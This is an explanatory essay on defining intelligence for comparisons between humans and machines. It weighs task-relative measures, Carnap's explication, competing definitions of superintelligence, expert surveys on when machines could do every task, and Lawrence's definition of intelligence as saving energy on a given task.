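# Defining intelligence so that humans and machines can be compared: performance on given tasks or superiority in every capability

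## What must be fixed before a human and a machine can be compared?

Intelligence is a general name for the ability to understand, learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists measure it in people with standard tests, and computer scientists have tried to build it into machines since the 1950s. Comparing the intelligence of people and machines requires a definition that applies to both and a way to measure it. No definition is generally accepted, and Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* mentions a survey that found hundreds. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing avoided the need for a definition by proposing a test in which a judge tries to tell a machine's written answers from a person's. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) notes that this test works best for machines at or below the human level. A machine that far outdoes people is easy to tell from a person, so it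 gets no credit for its greater ability.

### The choices behind a ranking

We can't say whether a human or a machine is more intelligent until we specify which tasks and measures count. Suppose a pocket calculator, a person with pencil and paper, and a language model each add 48,317 and 26,945. (A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives, which lets it answer questions.) All three will normally get 75,262, and the calculator will be the fastest. But the calculator can't explain why the carried digit moves one column to the left, and its display is too short for numbers of 5,000 digits. The person can add those numbers by the same method, given enough paper and patience.

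Common usage does not settle whether a program that performs one task well is intelligent. Wang observes that most people would not call a conventional arithmetic program intelligent. Ng, by contrast, considers a program that solves calculus problems extremely intelligent within calculus, probably more so than most people. On Ng's definition, intelligence is always specific to some kind of output. Pigeons that learn in 15 to 30 days to sort images of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy are therefore intelligent at that task, regardless of their other abilities.

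A task consists of a goal, the conditions under which someone or something pursues it, and a rule for judging success. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, points out that a person who multiplies reliably with a pencil fails without one, despite knowing the same rules. A fair comparison therefore requires deciding whether the person gets paper and whether the language model may use a calculator program. The result also depends on the rule for judging success. A language model that returns 75,252 fails if every digit must be right, but does very well if an error of one part in a thousand is acceptable.

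A comparison must specify its human reference group, the people whose performance stands for "human", because they could be accountants or seven-year-olds. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that AI researchers usually choose people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online volunteers. On one set of doctoral-level science questions, they report scores of about 70% for experts in the field and 85 to 88% for leading models. The models' lead would presumably have been much larger against a random sample of adults. They propose grading each question by the share *p* of the world's population that would answer it correctly, which gives the question a level L = −log_B(*p*). With a base B of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer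 is at level 2.

Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate *p* from the results of narrower groups. They could check the method only by using a subgroup's results to estimate those of everyone who took the same test. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on an open reasoning test and 12 to 16 on international school tests in mathematics and science. They could not check the estimates for humanity as a whole. Still, the proposal makes clear that the term "human level" leaves out which humans are meant and what share of them.

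A comparison must also specify which resources to count. A resource is anything an agent uses on a task, such as energy, time, data, actions or money, and an agent is anything that acts, human or machine. In *Living Together*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2017) treats intelligence as a property of actions in a context. His conditions are strict: the two agents must have the same goal and the same information about their surroundings, and the more intelligent is the one that reaches the goal with less resource. But even when the task is to add two numbers, a person draws on years of schooling, and a language model draws on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Whoever compares them has to decide whether to count those earlier resources.

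### From single tasks to a general claim

People who call a machine intelligent usually mean that it has a capability, a disposition to succeed at a whole class of tasks. An observer can only infer a capability from performance on a sample of those tasks, and the inference is riskier for machines than for people. Human abilities tend to come together, so an adult who adds five-digit numbers correctly can almost certainly count change and notice an absurd total on a bill, while a calculator that adds the same numbers can do neither.

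In formal theories, the environment is whatever receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In the example, it presents two numbers, takes in digits and returns a reward of 1 if they are right. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what has happened so far. Two different policies can give the same answers for every pair of five-digit numbers. One might use the carrying method taught in school, while another might look up each sum in a table of all 8.1 billion pairs. The table would be useless for six-digit numbers.

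Choi bases a definition of intelligence on this difference. A system's "intelligence density" is log N / C, where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its complete description, including program and data. As the numbers to be added get longer, the lookup table grows so fast that its density falls towards zero. A hard-wired adding circuit needs about twice the hardware for twice the digits, but log N also doubles, so its density stays constant. Choi says the circuit computes without knowing. The written method has a fixed length and covers numbers of any size, so its density grows without limit, and Choi says such a system knows addition. Language models and human brains fall into the same class as the written method.

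The measure partly explains why a circuit seems less intelligent than a schoolchild, but it is less helpful for ranking people and machines. At any given number of digits, a few lines of code for addition have a far higher density than a brain, whose description Choi puts at roughly 10^14 bits. Choi accepts this as a consequence of the brain's breadth. The conclusion about language models also assumes that their fixed weights contain a rule that stays correct at every length, which only testing could show. The density also depends on the domain and the level of description, so someone must still choose both.

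The remaining choice is how to put several results together. Imagine that a person and a program each attempt 100 items of three kinds, with these invented scores:

| Task | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Adding five-digit numbers | 90 | 98 |
| Solving arithmetic puzzles put in words | 85 | 70 |
| Finding the mistake in someone else's sum | 80 | 60 |

One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every item of a list and better on at least one. Dominance gives only a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, like the person and the program here, because each is better at something. Ranking them requires weights, numbers that set how much each task counts in a combined score. The scores don't determine which weights are right, and the winner depends on the weights chosen. With equal weights the person wins by 85 to 76, but the program wins if addition counts for more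 than about 69% of the total and the other two tasks share the rest equally.

If the program had scored 98, 90 and 80, it would have dominated, and no choice of positive weights could have put the person ahead. But adding a fourth task at which the person did better would have ended that dominance. In either case the table is a task-relative measure, because it ranks the two only on the stated tasks.

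### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

One response is to stop arguing about what intelligence really is and choose an operational definition, which specifies the measurement that decides whether, or how far, the term applies. The psychologist Edwin Boring did this for humans when he defined intelligence as what intelligence tests test. Such definitions are easy to produce, but it is harder to say why one is better than another. For example, time over 100 metres is exact and convenient to measure, but nobody would accept it as a measure of intelligence.

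The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty with probability, and in 1950 he set out a general procedure that he called explication. It is "the transformation of an inexact, prescientific concept" into an exact one (quoted in De Benedetto, 2023). Carnap judged the new concept by four criteria. Similarity means that the new concept can be used in most cases where the old one was, though considerable differences are allowed. Exactness means that precise rules govern its use and connect it to other scientific concepts. Fruitfulness means that it helps researchers state general laws. Simplicity matters least and is mainly used to choose between concepts that otherwise do equally well. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they gave up some similarity to the old concept of fish but gained one they could say much more about.

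All four are matters of degree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology* explains that no replacement for a vague concept is the correct one, only better or worse for a purpose. Carnap also noticed that concepts often develop in stages, from "warm" through "warmer than" to "25 degrees". "More intelligent than" belongs to the middle stage. The last stage is not always worth reaching. Carnap knew of psychological quantities that had exact tests but that researchers dropped because the numbers bore no lawful relation to anything else.

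The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that to replace a concept in this way is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many philosophical problems arise from imprecise language and disappear once the language improves. That answer is good enough for the concept of fish. But people who ask whether machines will surpass them in intelligence have a practical worry, and an exact definition that is remote from that worry would not address it. This is a reason to give weight to similarity between the new concept and the ordinary one.

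Wang applies Carnap's criteria to definitions of intelligence. On this account, a definition must fit an ordinary human being, must not rule out non-human intelligence from the start, and should not rely on words as vague as "mind" or "thinking". Wang also concedes that different definitions do well on different criteria, so the final choice is in effect a weighted sum, with each researcher setting the weights. Choosing between definitions therefore raises the same problem as the table of three tasks.

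### Chen's six definitions and his own

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) uses the four criteria to look for a definition that allows a fair comparison of people and AI systems. He examines six candidates and finds all of them inadequate.

IQ tests have served psychology well, but testers calculate scores from the spread of human results, and infants, animals and anyone unable to communicate with the tester get no score. Programmers can also train a system on the test items themselves, so a high score is little evidence of how it will perform elsewhere. The ability to solve complex problems is closer to what AI developers measure, but "complex" has no fixed meaning across people, let alone between people and machines. Chen adds a thought experiment in which a man inside a strong, fast robot solves many problems better than he does outside it, yet is no more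 intelligent.

Some researchers define intelligence as the ability to maximise reward. Chen objects that agents may value an external reward differently, so a child who dislikes marshmallows has no reason to wait for a second one. If the reward is internal, nobody can directly measure how much of it a person receives. Definitions based on adaptation to the environment are more popular among specialists. Chen includes among them Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's proposal that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In a survey of experts, 56% endorsed Wang's definition, which also belongs to this family, and none of the eight other definitions received as much support. Chen finds the family too broad because viruses and tardigrades also adapt very well, and he doubts that anyone could test an agent in every environment and add up the results.

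The AI researcher François Chollet favours defining intelligence as learning efficiency. Chen fairly objects that this would imply people become less intelligent as they grow up, because children learn some things faster than adults. Chen also rightly notes that learning curves can cross, with one student ahead for most of the course and another at the end. But Chen's objection that the definition presupposes unlimited data and computing power is odd, because efficiency only matters when these are scarce.

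The last of the six is prediction, which Chen likes best because a tester can check a prediction against what happens, and because it explains how an agent can reach goals at all. But an agent can predict well without acting on its predictions. Two people may both foresee rain while only one takes an umbrella, and a weather forecasting system predicts rain better than either of them but takes no action in response.

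Chen's own proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, fills this gap. Chen defines intelligence as correctly forecasting what will happen and benefiting from the forecast. He divides prediction into two kinds. Spontaneous prediction works slowly through possible futures without an outside trigger and revises them as news comes in. Reactive prediction responds to an event, as when someone sees a truck approaching and jumps aside. He calls the ability to benefit "gainability", which consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. Suppose two people expect a large olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves the olive presses early and rents them out at the height of the season. Their forecasts are equally good, but the second person gains more and is therefore more intelligent by Chen's definition.

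To measure this, Chen would put people and machines into microworlds, simulated settings in which the tester controls what everyone sees. In his example, the subject does the laundry. The tester sets the amount of washing, the weather and the reliability of the forecast, then asks when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in. The tester measures predictive accuracy from the answers and gainability from how wet the clothes are at the end.

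This would yield a measurement, but only of how well a subject does laundry. Chen gives no rule for combining the two resulting numbers, so an agent with better forecasts and wetter clothes can't be ranked against one with worse forecasts and drier clothes. He also does not say which microworlds to include or how much each should count. Dry clothes are the tester's goal. If the subject does not care about them, the test has the same defect as the marshmallow example, and if each subject pursues its own benefit, there is no common scale. "Benefit" looks no more exact than "complex". Under the heading of exactness, Chen argues mainly that his concept resembles human prediction, which is a point about similarity. The problem of the man in the robot also returns, because with the same forecast he can gain more than the man outside. Chen's solution is to give all subjects equal motor skills in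 the simulation, which means fixing the conditions of the task.

Chen says his definition cannot yet measure today's AI systems because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability, but he has not run the laundry test or any other to establish this. An AI agent that can issue commands in a simulation could take the test now and would get a score, perhaps a poor one. Romero and colleagues also cite measurements of how long a software task AI agents can complete on their own. Long tasks require planning and revising the plan, so this evidence is hard to reconcile with Chen's blanket denial. His hypothesis is best read as a suggestion about what to test. By his own account it is less simple than prediction alone, so it does not beat its rivals on all of Carnap's criteria, and his preference for it depends on how he weighs them.

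### The dispute over superintelligence

The same gap lies behind a dispute about machines that do not yet exist. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of systems that far exceed human cognitive performance. Lawrence objected in 2016 that Bostrom explains superintelligence as something that outdoes people in each of their intelligent capabilities but never defines intelligence, which makes his argument harder to ground. He noted that engineers can speak of superhuman precision in machine tools because they measure precision by the tolerance of the finished part. His own candidate definition ties intelligence to the energy that good decisions save in a given task. Wang shows that whether machines can surpass people may depend on the definition. They may well do so if intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, since their set keeps growing and ours hardly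 does. But if intelligence is a set of principles of thought, a machine that follows them may be more powerful than we are without having a higher kind of intelligence. A defender of Bostrom can reply that we need no definition if we can list human capabilities and measure each one, because a system that did better than people on all of them would be superior whatever intelligence is.

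## What does "better than humans at everything" claim?

To claim that a system does better than people at everything, someone has to decide what belongs on the list, which people to compare it with and how large the lead must be. The best-known descriptions of superintelligence differ on these points. The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, described an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with the later book, gave a definition that he had changed by the time of the book in 2014. Lawrence put the book's definition into his own words in 2016. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of AI, published a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public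 support for it. These are the exact words:

| Source | Lead | Over whom | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "far surpass" | "any man however clever" | "all the intellectual activities" |
| Bostrom, 2009 | "vastly outperforms" | "the best human brains" | "every significant cognitive domain" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "greatly exceeds" | "humans" | "virtually all domains of interest" |
| Lawrence, 2016 | "outperforming" | "humans" | "every intelligent capability that they express" |
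| Public statement, 2025 | "significantly outperform" | "all humans" | "essentially all cognitive tasks" |

### Lawrence's wording and Bostrom's

Lawrence's version is stronger than Bostrom's, which he was criticising. A machine that far exceeds people at 197 of 200 listed human capabilities would fail Lawrence's version but probably meet Bostrom's, although Bostrom gives no number for "virtually all". This difference weakens one of Lawrence's objections. He suspects that our emotional intelligence results from how little we can communicate compared with how much we can think, so a machine might need the same limitation to reproduce it. If he is right, it may be impossible to outdo people at every capability. But Bostrom could count emotional intelligence among the exceptions, unless many other abilities depend on it.

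Lawrence's "every" has some basis in Bostrom's 2009 essay, which uses the word, though only of "significant" domains. The third chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book instead refers to "many very general cognitive domains", a phrase he admits is still vague. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that divide the work. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't, but it need not be better or faster at the things people can do. It could therefore fail Lawrence's version on every item of the list. Such a system would meet Bostrom's main definition only if the "domains of interest" included a great deal that humans can't do at all. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually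 produce the others, which makes the mismatch less important in the long run.

Lawrence's complaint that Bostrom never defines intelligence is only partly true. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom uses the word for "the panoply of cognitive capacities", and he mentions creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning. Later in the 2014 book, where he argues that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, he means something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (finding effective ways to reach a goal). A machine that made excellent plans but had poor taste and little wisdom would be highly intelligent on the narrower account but uneven on the broader one. Bostrom gives no test for any of these capacities, so neither account is an operational definition, and Lawrence's comparison with machine tools, whose precision engineers can measure, still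 holds.

### Which humans, and with what help?

"Outperforms humans in virtually all domains" can mean beating any given person in nearly every domain, or beating the best person in nearly every domain. Suppose there are 1,000 domains, each with a different human champion, and a machine comes second in all of them. The machine fits the first reading, because it beats each champion in 999 domains, but not the second, because some human does better in every domain. Bostrom's 2014 wording can cover this machine, but Good's can't, because a machine that surpasses all the activities of any person must also beat each champion at the champion's own speciality.

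The comparison also changes if people may work together. No individual can design an airliner, but a company can. "All humans" in the 2025 statement could mean each person separately or humanity as a whole, which is much harder to beat. But organisations are not better than individuals at everything. In *Superintelligence 5*'s example, when someone steals chewing gum from a large shop, the company can react no faster than the employee standing there, even though it may have spent months working out procedures for such cases. A machine might likewise respond faster than any company but design worse aircraft.

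All the formulations in the table require a lead, and most require a large one, but some tasks don't allow this. Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, and the only way to improve on a correct sum is to reach it faster or with fewer resources. Dominance is less demanding because it permits ties on all items but one. Other definitions require only parity. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with human-like breadth, need only match or exceed a well-educated adult. A machine could meet that standard and still be far from superintelligent.

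Tools complicate the comparison further, now that many professionals work with AI. If the humans keep all their tools, the machine may have to beat a team that includes a copy of itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, avoid this problem by defining a "Superhuman AI Researcher" against humans who have no AI. Such a system exists roughly when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. They expect such a system in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their definition specifies the domain, the human team and its tools. It needs no list of research skills, because the company weighs them all when it chooses. But it covers only AI research, and a company might prefer the machines for their price or speed even if the humans had better ideas.

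### Why there is no fixed list of capabilities

A claim about every capability needs some way of counting them. Each capability covers a class of tasks, and people can draw its boundaries wherever they like. Teaching can count as one capability or as several, such as explaining fractions, noticing which pupil is lost and settling a quarrel. Suppose a machine is better than people at nine capabilities out of ten, and teaching is the exception. If someone splits teaching into eleven parts and people remain better at each, the machine is now better at only nine out of 20, although nobody's abilities have changed. Merging has the opposite effect, because a machine can have the better average on a merged capability while people remain ahead on some of its parts.

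One reply is that the list matters less as machines improve. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) includes the argument that the target is fairly fixed, because it depends on what humans can do, and that the range of tasks only humans can do is shrinking rapidly. This is a good reason not to expect the standard to keep moving forever. If critics can find human advantages only in narrower and narrower tasks, "virtually all" becomes easier to accept without an exact count. But a single remaining human advantage, however small, would still refute "every".

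Some tasks also favour humans by definition. Where the law requires jurors to be people, no machine can serve on a jury, however well it weighs the evidence. It makes sense to leave such tasks out, but it is hard to say which ones qualify. A machine could do part of a juror's work, such as weighing testimony, but could not be one of the defendant's peers. Similarly, some patients want comfort from another person. The machine fails if that wish is part of the task, but may pass if it is only a preference about who performs the task. Whoever lists the tasks to be compared has to settle such cases, and their choices could add or remove whole occupations.

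Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that such decisions always involve values. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes behaviour and expresses approval of it. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI by how well a system does most "economically valuable work", which treats other kinds of work as less important. Some researchers leave out physical tasks, but Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that requires a machine to make coffee in an ordinary American home. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that physical tasks seem no harder to test than others, so ease of measurement doesn't explain why researchers omit them. They are right that no list is neutral. Still, people who disagree about whether making coffee matters can agree on whether a machine did it, so a list chosen for contestable reasons can support a good task-relative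 measure.

### One survey, two questions about everything

Even experts don't seem to understand "everything" in one consistent way. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Respondents received randomly assigned questions. Of these respondents, 1,714 estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to ignore advantages that come from simply being human, such as in jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

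Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. For tasks, the averaged forecast reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. For occupations, it reached 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116. The 50% dates are therefore 69 years apart, and the two earlier editions of the survey had produced similar gaps:

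| Survey year | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The order of the dates is odd because an occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say that they don't know the cause of the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but this would explain the gap only if respondents expected disruption large enough to delay automation by decades. The occupations group also had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers first, and to name a job likely to be among the last automated. These concrete examples may have made full automation seem harder.

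Grace, Stewart and colleagues mention two more possibilities in the survey's 2024 preprint. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes the second mistake when it describes the question about occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

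The estimates also depended on how the question was asked. Some respondents gave the probability that machines would outperform people at all tasks by certain years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Others gave the years by which that probability would reach certain levels, and their answers implied a 50% chance within only 17 years. The survey usually offered years no more than 50 years ahead, so the date of 2116 depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curves.

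*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) presents a 2019 survey in which respondents estimated when machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" that humans can currently do. The word "almost" makes the goal easier, yet the date for a 50% chance was 2060, about the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which specified every task. This is weak evidence, because the samples and the rest of the wording also differed, but it suggests that respondents were picturing a generally very capable machine rather than checking whether it would outperform humans at every task.

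None of these dates is a reliable forecast today. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, the group ran a fourth edition of the survey in 2024 and expected to release the results soon. The April 2026 review of forecasting methods still treats the 2023 edition as the most recent large survey. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had generally expected too little.

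A newer panel answered a very detailed question. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, compared with human performance in 2025, and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

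This wording specifies the reference group, the year of comparison and the cost, and it replaces "every task" with a percentage. But the percentage brings back the problem of how to count tasks, since a system could handle 90% of a lawyer's tasks and fail at the few that clients depend on most. The wide range of dates also shows that much about the future remains uncertain even with careful wording.

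### Intelligence without winning everywhere

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, want AI researchers to stop aiming for generality. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival and that we overlook our weakness at most others. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is perhaps the best chess player in history but is good only by human standards, because he has no chance against a program that is not particularly hard to write.

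Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are partly talking about different things, an idealised brain and a real one, and the real one is what matters when comparing humans with machines. But if human abilities are narrow, outdoing humans at everything they do is a smaller achievement than it sounds, and superintelligence looks easier to reach.

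Their case for specialisation has a similar limit. A system that spreads finite energy over an unlimited number of tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist with the same energy should beat it. They conclude that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. But the specialist can be another machine, so a broad system could lose to specialised machines at every task and still beat every human, which is all that Bostrom's definition requires.

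They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of AGI. It is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and it can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. A system could do well on this measure without ever being ahead of humans on every task at once, because it could learn each task when the need arises. The measure also captures the advantage of a machine that learns a new job in an hour over one that needs a year, which a fixed test of existing skills misses.

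Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition because evaluators would need an ever-growing set of tests, but confirming that a system can learn any human task would require a similar set. Elsewhere they limit the claim to "anything important", and they leave open how to decide what is important or useful. A tester who measures how fast a system learns a sample of new tasks must still choose the tasks and their weights. The result may also depend on when the test ends, since a system that starts slowly can later overtake a faster starter.

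In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current AI systems have general intelligence. They start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They don't require it to excel at everything, since no person does. Any exact threshold would be arbitrary, they say, but we can still recognise that people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* gives extracts from the comment, along with replies from philosophers.

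That method works because everyone accepts people as an example of general intelligence. There is no agreed example of superintelligence, so people who use the term have more need to state a threshold. The comment's conclusion also does not settle the dispute over superintelligence, because a system can be generally intelligent and still do worse than people at many things.

Two replies in Daily Nous raise problems with the definition. Daniel Story notes that the four authors define general intelligence by what humans can do but then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. This looks inconsistent if controlling one's movements counts as a cognitive task. The inconsistency goes away if movement is left off the list, but that is again a choice about what matters. Tim Maudlin objects that good answers are not enough for intelligence, since a vast lookup table could give them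 without having any. His objection matters less for superintelligence if the claim concerns only how well a system performs, because a table that outperformed every human expert would satisfy that claim whether or not we called it intelligent.

Chen and his co-authors also deny that slow learning shows a lack of intelligence. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who reached it in a year. Goldfeder and colleagues would count the nine extra years against the slower learner and rate the faster one as more intelligent.

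## Why define intelligence as saving energy on a given task?

Anyone who counts nine extra years of study against a chess master is judging the master partly by time spent. In 2016, Lawrence made the saving of another resource, energy, part of the definition of intelligence itself. He defined intelligence as the "use of information to take decisions which save energy", where the saving must come "in pursuit of a given task". He called this a pocketknife definition because he wanted it to be portable and useful for many jobs.

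### The parts of the definition

Lawrence counts data, facts and rules as information. The information has to affect a decision, so a commuter who knows a shorter way home but takes the long way out of habit gets no credit for knowing it. Lawrence does not say what a decision is, which becomes a problem with very simple machines.

Lawrence uses "energy" to mean free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. A bath at room temperature holds far more heat than a phone battery stores, but nobody can run a phone on it. Lawrence needs the qualification because total energy never changes, so people can save energy only in the sense of not turning free energy into heat that can't do work.

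Lawrence added the words about a given task after agreeing with two readers, Rob Bensinger and Michael Tetelman, that his definition was sloppy. Without a task, staying in bed would often be the most intelligent way to spend a day. Once there is a task, staying in bed saves nothing, because the work is still undone. The addition also means that the definition measures intelligence only relative to a task. A child who gets lost balls back with little effort ranks high at fetching balls, but we can't infer from this how the child would rank at chess.

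*Narrowing the Intelligence Gap* (Lawrence, 2019) deliberately leaves open what the goal is. Some researchers want to include the goal in the definition, or expect goals to emerge from intelligence. Lawrence accepts that only sub-goals emerge this way. Someone who wants a ball back may then want to find out whether the neighbour is at home, but the wish for the ball does not come from intelligence.

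### Heat engines and inference engines

Lawrence explains his definition by comparison with a heat engine, which converts heat into useful work. He says intelligence works through an "inference engine", which uses information to conserve work by avoiding unnecessary actions. For example, a lorry's engine turns fuel into motion, and a driver who knows which customers are away saves fuel by skipping their streets.

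Lawrence likes the definition partly because it connects the great revolutions of the past, which were about energy, with the present one, which is about information. The comparison also suggests that intelligence may have a calculable limit. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that a heat engine working between a hot temperature T_h and a cold temperature T_c can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_c/T_h of the heat into work. With steam at 450 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, the limit is one third, however well the engine is designed. Lawrence admits that nobody yet knows the corresponding limit for intelligence.

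Such a limit is hard to find for an inference engine. A heat engine's input and output are both measured in joules, so its efficiency is a simple fraction. An inference engine takes in information, and its output is the work that the information lets an agent avoid. To measure that saving, someone has to estimate what the agent would have done without the information, and assuming a foolish alternative makes the saving look large. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) avoids this estimate by measuring work done instead of work avoided. It defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system converts irreversible information processing into goal-directed work, though someone must still decide which work served the goal.

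Lawrence has since looked for a firmer link in physics. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny demon that watches gas molecules and opens a door only for the fast ones. It would separate hot gas from cold without doing any work, and an engine could then run on the temperature difference. One explanation of why this can't succeed is Landauer's principle, which states that erasing information gives off heat. The demon must eventually clear its memory, which takes at least as much energy as its sorting provided. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, Lawrence (2025) infers that decisions must have some relation to thermodynamic entropy. He wonders whether today's investments in superintelligence resemble the old investments in perpetual motion, and the slides for his *Information and Intelligence* (2026) include the question "Same fundamental impossibility?"

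Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit is k_B·T·ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so at the minimum a kilojoule could erase more than 10²³ bits. Intelligence therefore requires energy and can't be unlimited, but this minimum doesn't cap it near the human level. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense only has to be much better than people, so the minimum doesn't rule it out the way physics rules out perpetual motion.

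### Energy, time or bandwidth?

Lawrence's 2017 version of the definition applies first to actions, so the same person can act intelligently at one time and stupidly at another. Ranking two people requires combining the judgments of many of their actions. This version also counts resources in general, and available energy is only one possible measure of them.

People also have limited bandwidth, the amount of information a channel can carry per second. Lawrence estimates that they talk or read at no more than 60 bits per second, so they have to choose carefully what to communicate. The screenwriter Beau Willimon described a scene to him in which a man comes home to find his partner, whose mother has been seriously ill, sitting silently on the sofa. He goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil she bursts into tears, because she realises that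 he has understood what has happened without a word between them.

This is a very intelligent act when measured by bandwidth but a poor one when measured by energy. Heating half a litre of water takes well over 100 kilojoules, far more than saying "I'm so sorry". Measuring energy instead of bandwidth therefore reverses the ranking of the two actions.

The 2019 version, the shortest, defines intelligence as "the use of information to achieve goals more efficiently". Efficiency now refers to energy "or maybe time", and these can also conflict. A driver who travels at 130 kilometres an hour instead of 90 arrives sooner but burns more fuel. If one driver saves both time and fuel, the ranking is clear. Otherwise someone has to decide how many minutes a litre of fuel is worth, which is the problem of weights again, applied to time and energy instead of tasks.

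Using time as the only resource has another drawback. In a comment on MinibearRex's repost (2012) of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Richard Kennaway points out that a score per second rises with a machine's clock speed, yet running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent. Lawrence's definition would have a milder form of this problem if time were the resource, because the faster calculator would count as more intelligent only at arithmetic.

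The 2019 version also measures information in bits, as the mathematician Claude Shannon did. One bit is what a person learns from the result of a fair coin toss. Bits measure exactly how surprising a message is, but not whether it helps. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, argues that any thermodynamic measure of intelligence therefore needs a "usefulness filter", which counts only what helps a system to survive, predict and control. Lawrence's definition filters out useless facts because they save no energy.

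### A ball in the neighbour's garden

Lawrence illustrates the definition with the task of retrieving a ball kicked over a fence. Normally the direct route is the most intelligent because it takes the least energy. If the ball has landed in an angry neighbour's garden, it may be better to look first or take a roundabout route with some cover, because an argument could use more energy than the direct route saves. Lawrence gives no figures, so the figures below are invented.

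Walking straight over and back takes 2 kilojoules (kJ). The neighbour appears with probability 0.3, and the escape and the argument then take another 20 kJ. The covered route takes 5 kJ and is always safe. Looking over the fence first takes 0.5 kJ and shows without error whether the neighbour will appear, so the child can then choose the route that takes less energy.

| Plan | Neighbour stays in | Neighbour appears | Expected cost |
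|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight over | 2 kJ | 22 kJ | 8 kJ |
| Take the covered route | 5 kJ | 5 kJ | 5 kJ |
| Look, then choose | 2.5 kJ | 5.5 kJ | 3.4 kJ |

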